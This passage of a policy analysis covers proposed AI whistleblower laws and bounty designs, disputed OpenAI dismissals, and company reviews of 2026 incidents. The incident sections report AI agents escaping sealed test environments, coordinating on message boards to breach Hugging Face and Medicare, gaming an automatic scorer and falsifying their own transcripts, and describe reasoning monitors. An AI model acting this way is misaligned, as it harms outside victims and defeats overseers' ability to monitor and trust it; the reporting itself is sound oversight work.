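Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced S. 1792 on 15 May 2025, and the US Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Republican Jay Obernolte sponsors the House companion bill, H.R. 3460, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Both the original bill and the amendment cover contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with adding them.

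In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and vote but fails if a single senator objects. The same procedure had failed earlier that month for another AI bill, which would have required developers to install an emergency "kill switch". News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that only Rand Paul objected to that bill, arguing that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements.

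Grassley's attempt didn't succeed either. Legal 500 described his bill as still pending on 5 November, and no vote appears to have followed. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December, though the AI provisions getting attention concerned chip exports. If neither bill enacts the protections before the new Congress meets in January, lawmakers will have to reintroduce them.

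### Two broader bills

Obernolte also helped write two broader proposals with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The first, the Great American AI Act, is a discussion draft published in June 2026. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says it would extend the leading state laws against retaliation to the whole country. Particle News' *House releases bipartisan 269-page Great American AI Act discussion draft*, an aggregator's summary, says it would protect workers and contractors who report "AI violations" and offer strong remedies.

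S. 1792 also uses the term "AI violation", so the two proposals might be quite close, depending on how the draft defines it. If the term covered only illegal conduct, the draft would leave out many of the dangers that prompted these bills.

The draft would also suspend, for three years, state laws on how companies develop AI models (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If the suspension covered SB 53's whistleblower section, a risk evaluator in California would have to rely on the new federal protection, and she would be worse off if it were narrower than SB 53's. A contractor in Texas would almost certainly gain from the federal protection.

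Obernolte introduced the second proposal, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with Trahan among the co-sponsors, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its main protection for insiders is a confidential route for reporting critical safety incidents, which the government would have to open within 180 days of the law's passage (PolicyRisk, 2026). This would help an employee whose company has hidden an incident, but not necessarily one who wants to report a danger before anything has happened. The company could also still guess who used the route. S. 1792 deals with that problem by giving the employee a remedy after the company finds out.

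Trahan is reworking the bill and may proceed without Obernolte. The revised version would override only state AI laws that are less strict, so SB 53's protections would be more likely to survive than under the June draft.

### What companies promise their staff

A company can offer more than the law requires, or use a contract to discourage reports that the law allows. OpenAI's agreements became the main example of such contracts. The whistleblowers who complained to the SEC in July 2024 about the loss of awards also objected that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.

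An SEC rule forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements or any other means to impede people from contacting the agency about possible securities violations. An agreement can break the rule even if the company never enforces it, because its terms may deter employees from reporting. OpenAI says it has corrected its agreements, but its staff may never learn what the SEC concluded about the complaint over them.

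The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites agreements of this kind as a reason for Grassley's bill, S. 1792, which 22 groups had endorsed in a joint letter. The bill would make an agreement to waive its protections unenforceable, but a company could still ask an employee who doesn't know that to sign one.

Most companies' internal policies are hard to judge from outside. When campaigners looked at six AI companies in mid-2025, only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy, which it did after the public criticism of its exit agreements. None of the six published figures on how many reports it received or what happened to them. Some may have published more since, but they have little legal reason to. SB 53 requires companies to tell eligible employees about their rights. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to inform workers about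 their whistleblower policy every year, and mentions posting it on a website only as one way to make it available.

A published policy would help job applicants compare companies. Figures on outcomes would be more informative, since a company can have an excellent policy that nobody trusts enough to use.

### The disputed dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI has dismissed several safety staff in disputed circumstances. In April 2024 it reportedly fired the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

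In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive. Sayidali and colleagues, relying on Wall Street Journal reporting, write that she had objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety weeks before. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove retaliation, because people who raise concerns can also commit misconduct.

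The best documented dispute began on 1 October 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers. OpenAI first said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Common Dreams. It accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded that the company seemed to be "firing whistleblowers", though neither side had given a detailed account at that point.

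The three were Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI had let METR examine internal records of that incident, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact at the company. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his post: "To be clear, talking to METR was my job."

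Korbak believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning colleagues that the company was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies ever sharing its intellectual property.

In an open letter, the three wrote that they had coordinated with board members and top executives when communicating with outsiders. They also denied being the source of a press article about OpenAI's new models, which are harder to monitor. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* also reports that Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email and told an executive about it.

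OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described. In the full statement, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and promises to keep working with outside assessors, whom the three researchers feared it would now drop.

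Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, and may have good reasons to keep a personnel matter private. The researchers' account is more specific, but they may not know everything the investigation found. Dismissing three people who worked with outside safety groups would make sense if OpenAI wanted to discourage such contact, but also if all three had broken the same rule.

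Even if the researchers' account is accurate, the law might not protect them. If Korbak worked in California and OpenAI fired him for his internal warnings, SB 53 could protect him, provided he reasonably believed that the loss of monitoring created a catastrophic risk. SB 53 probably wouldn't protect him if OpenAI fired him for what he told METR, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company. S. 1792 also doesn't list outside evaluators among the people an employee can tell.

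So a researcher whose job includes talking to outside evaluators may be least protected when she speaks candidly to them. Her safest course under current law is to give the same warning to a supervisor, and to a public authority if necessary. Kodama and Chen advise employees to consult a lawyer before reporting, even internally, and note that many whistleblower lawyers offer a free first consultation.

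## What would a bounty scheme for AI companies have to change?

A bounty scheme for AI companies would need either much larger fines than California's SB 53 allows or awards that don't depend on a fine. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a 10 to 30 percent share of the largest fine would be $100,000 to $300,000. Under the SEC's rules, a fine for a single violation wouldn't qualify the whistleblower for any award, because the fine would have to exceed $1 million.

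### The size of the gap

If the engineer were certain to receive 30 percent of the fine, the fine would have to be about $6.7 million to replace her $2 million of equity. If she had a one in ten chance of receiving the award, the fine would have to be about $67 million for her expected award to match that equity, which is equivalent to 67 maximum fines under SB 53.

| Fine collected | Award at 10% | Award at 30% | Average value of a one-in-ten chance at the 30% award |
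|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53 maximum for one violation) | $100,000 | $300,000 | $30,000 |
| $6.7 million | $670,000 | $2 million | $200,000 |
| $20 million | $2 million | $6 million | $600,000 |
| $67 million | $6.7 million | $20 million | $2 million |

These figures assume that she will certainly lose the equity. If the chance of retaliation is 60 percent, as in the earlier calculation, a $40 million fine is enough. Some of her colleagues have far more at stake. Beri and Baker cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta offered several of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. Someone giving up that much would need a guaranteed 30 percent of a $333 million fine, so a bounty probably can't fully compensate the best-paid researchers.

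The SEC's scheme fills little of this gap. By March 2026 the agency had brought only one AI-related fraud case under its current leadership, according to Debevoise.

### Raising the fines

The simplest change is to keep the whistleblower's percentage of the fine and raise the fine. Beri and Baker want fines high enough to cancel out what a company expects to gain by breaking the law. They draw on an economic model by Yehonatan Givati, in which the best reward rises with the company's gain and the whistleblower's personal cost. Both are unusually high in AI, so Beri and Baker would go above the SEC's 30 percent unless the fines were large enough to make up the difference.

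A fixed maximum fine is hard to set because AI companies vary widely in size. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes and $67 million in a little over a day. For a company just above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, $67 million is more than 13 percent of a year's revenue. A fine of 1 percent of revenue would be $200 million for the large company and $5 million for the small one. A 30 percent award would then be $60 million at the large company and $1.5 million at the small one, so an engineer at the small company still couldn't recover $2 million.

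Larger fines also give a company more reason to hide violations and to fight a case through every appeal, which delays the award. They make the regulator's mistakes more harmful too. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than their chance of succeeding, because a company that expects a fine whether or not it complies has little reason to comply. They also see a political risk in very generous bounties, which companies might cite as a reason to resist audits. They suggest it may be better to start small and extend the scheme to more laws over time.

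A legislature could begin with violations that are easy to prove. Sayidali and colleagues mention an $18 million penalty under the SEC's rule against contracts that deter staff from reporting. A bounty of 10 to 30 percent of that penalty would be $1.8 million to $5.4 million. Under an AI law with a similar rule and similar fines, an employee who handed over an illegal exit agreement could receive a reasonable bounty, and nobody would need to evaluate a model to check the claim.

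### The chip-smuggling bill

Percentage awards fit some AI-related offences well, such as the illegal exports targeted by the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which can involve a lot of money. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites a statement from the office of Senator Mike Rounds, the bill's sponsor, that reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each. A fine of $50 million, half the value of a $100 million transaction, would produce an award of $5 million to $15 million.

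Export officials also depend heavily on tips. Lawfare describes how an outside research firm, TechInsights, noticed that a chip made by TSMC had apparently ended up in a Huawei product. TechInsights told TSMC, which reported the violation to the American authorities. By then millions of chips had gone to China. Chips are comparatively easy for outsiders to study, because anyone can buy a product and take it apart, which they can't do with an unreleased AI model.

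The bill would put the scheme in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The version introduced in the US Congress in April 2025 departs from the SEC's rules in several useful ways:

- Its award provisions contain no $1 million minimum, so a small fine can still produce an award.
- Officials would have 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and, if so, open an investigation, which they would normally have to finish within another 180 days.
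- Whistleblowers would get an update every 30 days, though officials could leave out anything that might compromise the investigation.
- Officials could bar someone who repeatedly sends reports that aren't credible, whereas the SEC's ban applies to frivolous claims for awards.

An AI safety scheme could copy most of this but would need a faster route for imminent dangers. The bill also says only that officials "may" pay an award. The 10 percent minimum applies only if they decide to pay, so a whistleblower can't be sure of receiving anything.

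The Senate passed an amended version on 20 May 2026, unanimously according to Senator Rounds' office (*Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China Unanimously Passes*). The House does not appear to have voted on it since. A scandal over Nvidia's links to China gave chip legislation new momentum in November, but Lau and colleagues don't name this bill among the candidates for the annual defence bill. It will lapse unless the House acts before January.

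### Paying for dangers that break no law

Even with much larger fines, a percentage scheme pays nothing for reporting a danger that is legal, but a public fund could. If it paid a fixed $2 million per award, ten awards a year would cost $20 million, less than the $25 million the Treasury has committed to the new fraud programme. Whistleblowers would also know the amount in advance. But taxpayers would pay for the fund unless the legislature charged AI companies a levy, and a later legislature could cut the fund before a whistleblower was paid.

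Deciding what counts as a danger is harder. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, recommends protecting reports of a "substantial and specific" danger. Illinois uses this standard for all employees, who need only a good-faith belief that the danger exists. That makes sense for protection, since nobody should lose their job over an honest mistake. But a bounty with the same standard would pay $2 million for honest mistakes, so somebody has to verify the danger before any payment.

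Even good experts would make expensive errors if most reports were wrong. If an office received 100 reports, 5 of them about real dangers, and its experts judged correctly nine times out of ten, they would on average confirm 4.5 of the real dangers and 9.5 of the 95 false ones. The 14 awards would total $28 million, about two-thirds of it paid to people who were mistaken. If a second team had to agree, and its errors were independent of the first team's, the office would make about five awards, one of them by mistake. But two teams that use the same test methods would probably make some of the same errors, so the real improvement would be smaller.

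The fund would also have to avoid paying people for doing their ordinary work. An evaluator's job is to find dangerous capabilities, so she shouldn't collect $2 million for a finding that her company handled properly. The fund could pay only if the company hid the danger or failed to respond to it, a test similar to the one in S. 1792, the bill that would protect AI whistleblowers.

Existing schemes deal with this problem by restricting when compliance and audit staff can receive awards. If an AI scheme treated evaluators the same way, it would exclude many of the people who know most. The chip bill offers a possible compromise, lifting its restriction 120 days after the employee reports internally, or earlier if the company is obstructing an investigation or the report is needed to stop conduct likely to cause significant financial harm. An AI version should also count physical harm and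 shorten the wait.

### Protecting the equity

A legislature could instead make sure that the engineer keeps her equity, which would cost the public almost nothing.

Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to add one sentence that explicitly makes cancelling a whistleblower's equity illegal retaliation. They warn that without it, a court might consider the value of a private company's shares too speculative to compensate. Courts could avoid the valuation problem by ordering the company to return the shares themselves. But employees of private AI companies can often sell shares only when the company arranges a sale, so a company could let a whistleblower keep her shares but exclude her from the next sale. The law should also prohibit this form of retaliation.

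A bounty could fill a gap in this approach. If the engineer truthfully reports a serious danger, the company's value may fall, and her shares would fall with it even if nobody retaliates. A 10 percent drop would cost her $200,000, and she would have no claim for that loss under a law against retaliation.

Ganz and Koch suggest a measure between protection and a bounty. Companies that retaliate would be fined based on their revenue, and ideally the fine would go to the whistleblower, as California's penalties for retaliation already do. At a large company that could be far more than most bounties, but the whistleblower would get the money only if the company punished her, so the fine is more a strong deterrent to retaliation than a reward for reporting.

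### Paying part of the award early

Even a generous award may arrive too late to pay for a lawyer or replace a lost salary. A scheme could pay a modest sum once officials have verified the report and the rest after the company pays a fine.

Based on the pay data quoted earlier, a first payment of $150,000 would cover roughly six months' salary, excluding equity, for the median engineer at Anthropic. If officials verified 40 reports a year, the first payments would cost $6 million.

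Some of those cases would later collapse, and the government would probably have to write off the money, since recovering it from a whistleblower who had lost her job would be harsh and would frighten others. A defendant's lawyers would also point out that a key witness had already taken money from the government. If the first payment is too small, it might put off people who would have reported for moral reasons. Linking it to lost salary and legal costs could reduce that risk, because the payment would look more like support than a price for information.

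### Fine-insured bounties

The most radical proposal, the fine-insured bounty, would hand much of the enforcement to private parties. Under this scheme, an idea associated with the economist Robin Hanson, whoever proves a violation receives the whole fine, and anyone who might commit one must carry insurance to cover the fine.

An engineer with a one-in-ten chance of success needs a fine of $20 million to break even if she receives all of it, compared with $67 million if she receives 30 percent. The insurance guarantees that the money is there and gives the insurer a reason to watch the company. An insurer that expects a 2 percent chance each year of paying $20 million has to charge at least $400,000 a year, and it might offer a discount to companies that let it inspect their safety tests.

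The scheme encourages collusion. Beri and Baker say an award should always be smaller than the sanction, since otherwise the company and the whistleblower could break the law together and split the surplus. Insurance makes this worse, because a company could commit a violation, have a friendly employee report it, and share the $20 million that the insurer paid. Insurers would look for such fraud, but they would have very few past cases from which to estimate the risk of a violation. People hunting for fines would have a strong incentive to spy on AI companies, and some would probably take model secrets. Because the award is still a fine, someone who reports a danger that breaks no law would get nothing.

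### Why many advocates stop at protection

Specialists disagree about whether AI whistleblowers need payment. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes to require frontier developers to obtain official approval for their models, calls for both protecting and rewarding whistleblowers to make the rules easier to enforce. Beri and Baker also want both. They know of only one other paper devoted to designing whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which they describe as more theoretical than their own.

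LawAI recommends protecting AI whistleblowers but doesn't suggest paying them, though it mentions that a few federal laws pay whistleblowers. It describes a whistleblower law as a cheap way for the government to gather information, and expects little opposition because such a law places a minimal burden on industry. LawAI wrote that S. 1792, which contained no reward, met almost all of its recommendations. The July 2026 guide by Ganz and Koch, published by AIWI, also proposes no bounty. It instead proposes that any punishment within 90 days of a report be presumed retaliatory, and that managers who retaliate be criminally liable.

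The disagreement depends partly on why insiders stay silent. Protection may be enough for those who want to report but are afraid. Others would rather not get involved, and protection gives them no new reason to report, because at best it leaves them as well off as if they had stayed silent, whereas a bounty could persuade some of them.

Protection still seems the better place to start. It works for dangers that break no law, and it doesn't require anyone to put a price on a report. A bounty also can't repair a whistleblower's reputation in a small industry. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* addresses this problem with a rule that bars employers from retaliating against someone for whistleblowing in a previous job.

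### Who should receive and check the tips

LawAI proposes a hotline or a designated government office, preferably in an agency that already handles sensitive information about AI. Before SB 53 passed, LawAI considered the Bureau of Industry and Security the natural choice if the government kept its then-current reporting requirements for frontier developers.

Recent events make that choice look riskier. The New York Times reported that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company suspected of smuggling chips, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. House Democrats are also investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the Commerce Secretary's family influenced his decisions. Lau and colleagues summarise the affair and note that the department says it followed proper procedure. Even if it did, an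 engineer at a politically connected company might hesitate to send her only tip to the department. She would be safer if the law let her choose between several authorities, as S. 1792 does.

Ganz and Koch would also have agencies publish anonymised figures on how many reports they receive, what happens to them and how long they take. They recommend fixed deadlines for replying and cite the EU directive, which requires an acknowledgement within 7 days and substantive feedback within 3 months.

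The office would need staff who understand frontier models, or at least quick access to people who do. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 employees to sort tens of thousands of tips a year. An AI office could save its experts' time by separating claims it can check against documents from claims that may require new tests. If an employee says that her company hid a failed test, investigators can compare the internal result with what the company published. If she says that the model is too dangerous to release, experts may have to repeat the tests. The office should ask for documents in both cases and run new tests only when the documents don't settle the matter.

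Employees might file fewer weak reports if they could get advice first. Beri and Baker propose an official advice body that would help people work out whether they have reasonable cause to suspect a violation. AIWI already runs a service, Third Opinion, where insiders can anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information.

### Keeping model secrets safe

A carelessly drafted bounty law could make it easier to steal AI technology. LawAI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring away one employee. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help someone reproduce it.

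Federal law already has a partial solution. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people from liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An AI engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law falls outside this immunity, so the government could pay her for a report and her employer could then sue her over it. Any scheme that rewards such reports has to extend the immunity to them.

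LawAI suggests that if companies still worry about their secrets, the law could protect only reports made to a designated office that can store them securely. This conflicts with letting whistleblowers choose among several authorities. A reasonable compromise would let several authorities accept tips but require them to pass technical material to one secure office.

The office rarely needs the most valuable secret, the model's weights. Anyone with these numbers and enough computing power can run the model. An employee can usually use test results, messages and the release memo to show what happened. If experts need to examine the model, they can do so on the company's own systems. An office that collected weights from several developers would be an obvious target for hackers.

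### Staff on visas

For many foreign employees, the most urgent problem is staying in the country, which a bounty doesn't solve. If an engineer whose visa depends on her job is fired, she may have to leave the United States long before any bounty is paid, and she would find it harder to pursue a retaliation claim from abroad. Ganz and Koch would let her stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe that what she reported happened. Some people who expected to lose their jobs might file reports just to gain time, but the test should exclude baseless claims.

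Beri and Baker suggest offering S visas, an American visa category for informants, to whistleblowers from other countries. This could help reveal violations outside the United States, for example if someone at a Taiwanese chip factory knows about illegal exports. The chip bill would make non-citizens eligible for awards, but an award is little use to informants who aren't safe at home. To attract these informants, an AI scheme would have to decide on their visas soon after verifying their reports, without waiting for a fine.

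## How have AI companies reviewed their own crises so far?

AI companies have so far reviewed their own crises voluntarily, so each company has decided who investigates, what the investigators can see and how much to publish. The reviews from the summer of 2026 were much more open than OpenAI's review of its 2023 board crisis. But in the most serious case, the attack on Hugging Face, no independent reviewer looked into why OpenAI staff who had seen early warnings let the tests continue.

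### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The new board, formed as part of the deal that reinstated him, hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out what had happened.

The lawyers held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents over about three months. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of their conclusions but not the report itself. According to the summary, the lawyers found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down. They also found that the old directors had been entitled to dismiss him, but that his conduct hadn't made it necessary, and that the dispute wasn't about product safety or the company's finances. Altman rejoined the board, and OpenAI announced a whistleblower hotline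 and stricter rules on conflicts of interest.

WilmerHale seems to have had very good access, but the public learned little from its review. The summary omits which of Altman's statements the old directors had objected to and what the documents showed about those statements. The conclusions may well be right, but the lawyers' client was a board that owed its position to Altman's return, and outsiders would need the full report to judge whether that influenced them.

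### How the Hugging Face attack came to light

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It runs such tests without its usual safeguards to see the most a model can do, and relies on a sealed environment to keep the AI agents off the internet and apart from one another. Each agent had to break into a piece of software in a particular way and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of the company's models.

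About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Those counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. It did not know who was responsible when it announced the incident on 16 July and said it had informed law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's security alerts led its staff to the agents. The two companies compared findings on 20 July and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI said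 so publicly on 21 July.

As the victim, Hugging Face could investigate its own systems and publish what it found. Fortune (2026) describes the company's technical postmortem, which appeared in late July. Adrien Carreira, who helped write it, said his main takeaway was that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's own staff ran the company's review with outside lawyers, who brought in experts including the security firm CrowdStrike. The company published its findings on 26 August, 37 days after it had connected its agents to the attack. The technical report from OpenAI is frank about how early the trouble began:

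- **12 May:** An agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Such notes gradually became a message board.
- **Late May:** An OpenAI team saw an agent using the board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to.
- **27 June:** A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
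- **4 and 5 July:** The agents' activity crashed a shared software service. Responders found that the agents had taken control of it and rebuilt it, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July.
- **8 July:** Agents set up a new message board, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of it.

About six weeks before the attack, someone at OpenAI knew that agents were using a message board. But the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know the board existed or understand why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warning signs. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a shorter post from the same day it wrote "should have".

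A root-cause analysis would also cover what the team that noticed the board in May did with the information, and what the on-call staff knew when they let the June run continue. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it detects and responds to such incidents.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring system, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but a test on this incident may overstate how well the system works, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the same incident to improve it. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the June alert didn't stop the run.

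To address that problem, OpenAI now requires responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also locked away the model most responsible for the attack, paused some training, restricted its test systems' internet access and required monitoring for its more capable models whenever they train or take tests with access to tools. Its internal safety group and a board committee reviewed the fixes, but many were still under way in August. The plan mostly doesn't say who is responsible for each one or when it is due.

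### What the outside researchers could see

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, produced a joint report. They took no fee, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

The original plan was to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers began with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and OpenAI soon added about 200 more. It had chosen these transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. The researchers received the full contents of the message board, about 1.2 million entries, late on the last day.

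OpenAI invited the researchers back for two more days in early August, and they tested how complete the transcripts were. They took a random sample of messages, 15 of which concerned the attack, and could trace only three of those 15 to an agent in their data. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. It then collected about 1,200 transcripts using a simpler search and invited the researchers back for another two days, when they could trace 99 out of 100 sampled messages.

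The researchers learned only on their third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. If OpenAI had limited them to the original two days, they would have seen less than a third of the activity and missed the tampering. They had warned about the gaps in their drafts, so readers would at least have known that something was missing.

OpenAI deserves credit for repeating a test that showed its first selection was inadequate and then supplying better data, but nothing required it to invite anyone back.

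### What they added

The outside researchers gave a different account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's August post says a main reason was that the agents were looking for solutions online. METR found that the agents seemed more interested in learning how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden strings, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

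The two accounts overlap, since OpenAI also describes the agents as preoccupied with the scorer, but the difference in emphasis matters for prevention. If agents are mainly trying to get the answers, a company can guard the answers better. If they are mainly trying to pass a test they can't pass honestly, it helps to reward them for reporting that a task is impossible, which OpenAI is now doing more.

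The researchers also found that, of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part, even though agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI's post quotes some that refused. The researchers looked for agents that had tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

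At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained falsified records of an agent's actions. The cases found were small, obvious tests, apparently meant to help agents fool the scorer rather than people. They still matter for future reviews because investigators of AI incidents depend heavily on transcripts, and a more skilful agent might leave a false one that nobody notices.

### What they could not establish

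The agreement with OpenAI limited the researchers to seven questions about the agents. It left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had penetrated its systems, how good its own investigation was and whether its planned fixes would help. It also left out how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

OpenAI also limited the period to 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. That excluded the warnings in May and the week after 13 July, when agents took control of part of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI is therefore the only source for its account of the warnings it missed. METR's team didn't see the company's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

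Even on the questions they were allowed to investigate, the researchers faced serious obstacles. They couldn't run experiments on the model behind about 95 percent of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access to it, even for OpenAI's own researchers. The three reviewers also had far too much material to read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. Sol made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agents it was analysing, and once failed to make clear that an agent's conduct had been malicious and deceptive. The researchers didn't catch Sol lying, but said they couldn't rule it out.

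OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The researchers' private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version. In return, the researchers could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without acknowledgement, and they wrote that it hadn't. This is a useful safeguard because readers at least learn whether the reviewers are satisfied.

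METR also faced a subtler pressure, because it hoped to be invited to investigate future incidents. The researchers acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from bringing in outsiders, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but air-crash investigators don't face the same pressure, because they don't need an airline's goodwill to investigate its next crash.

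They also relied on conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. Korbak's dismissal, whatever the real reason for it, may make other employees more careful about what they tell an outside reviewer.

### Anthropic searches its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted a review at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 23 July Anthropic stopped its cyber tests and began searching its records for similar cases. By 24 July it had found three incidents. On 27 July it notified the organisations its models had broken into, except for one that it had still not managed to reach when it published its findings on 30 July.

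Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which models had broken into real systems. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets, and Anthropic had told them they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment. In the most serious incident, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

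The earliest incidents dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for about three months. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached had spotted the intrusion. This is the best example so far of what a voluntary review can achieve, because Anthropic might have kept quiet without anyone finding out.

Anthropic admits that both it and Irregular could have checked the internet connections before the tests and read the records more carefully afterwards. It is also fairly open about its models' behaviour, reporting that the oldest of the three models involved carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

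Anthropic judged overall that these incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. This may be right, since the models had been told that everything around them was a simulation. But it is also the more comfortable conclusion for a company that sells the models, and Anthropic reached it within a week, working with the firm whose test environment was involved. An independent reviewer might put more weight on the model that kept going.

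Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a review with METR, which would get all the transcripts and be able to run the relevant models, better access than it had at OpenAI. A month later the review was still only a plan, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and the company's own in-depth analysis was still under way. By then Anthropic also had to analyse a further incident, which the UK AI Security Institute had reported from its own tests of one of the models.

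Meanwhile, Anthropic changed its practices and prepared to resume testing. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* lists tighter containment and monitoring, new rules for outside testing firms, changes to the models and a temporary move of 150 product engineers to mainly security work. Fixing an open internet connection before the full analysis is finished clearly makes sense. But if METR later concludes that the models' behaviour was the bigger problem, some of that effort may have been misdirected.

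### The Medicare case

In June 2026 OpenAI's agents gained access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, between ten days and nearly six weeks after it found out and at least ten weeks after the agents gained access.

OpenAI may have needed time to work out what had happened, but it contacted Hugging Face on the same day that it found evidence of a connection. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and had found traces leading to OpenAI's systems, so it would probably have identified the company soon anyway. The Australian government, by contrast, apparently depended on OpenAI to tell it. Legal reporting deadlines are meant to prevent companies from deciding for themselves whether and when to report.

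The METR investigation was very unlikely to uncover the Medicare case, because almost all its transcripts dated from July and the agreement excluded attacks on other organisations unless they were a step towards Hugging Face. This is a concrete drawback of the narrow scope, since OpenAI's agents had reached another outside organisation only weeks earlier.

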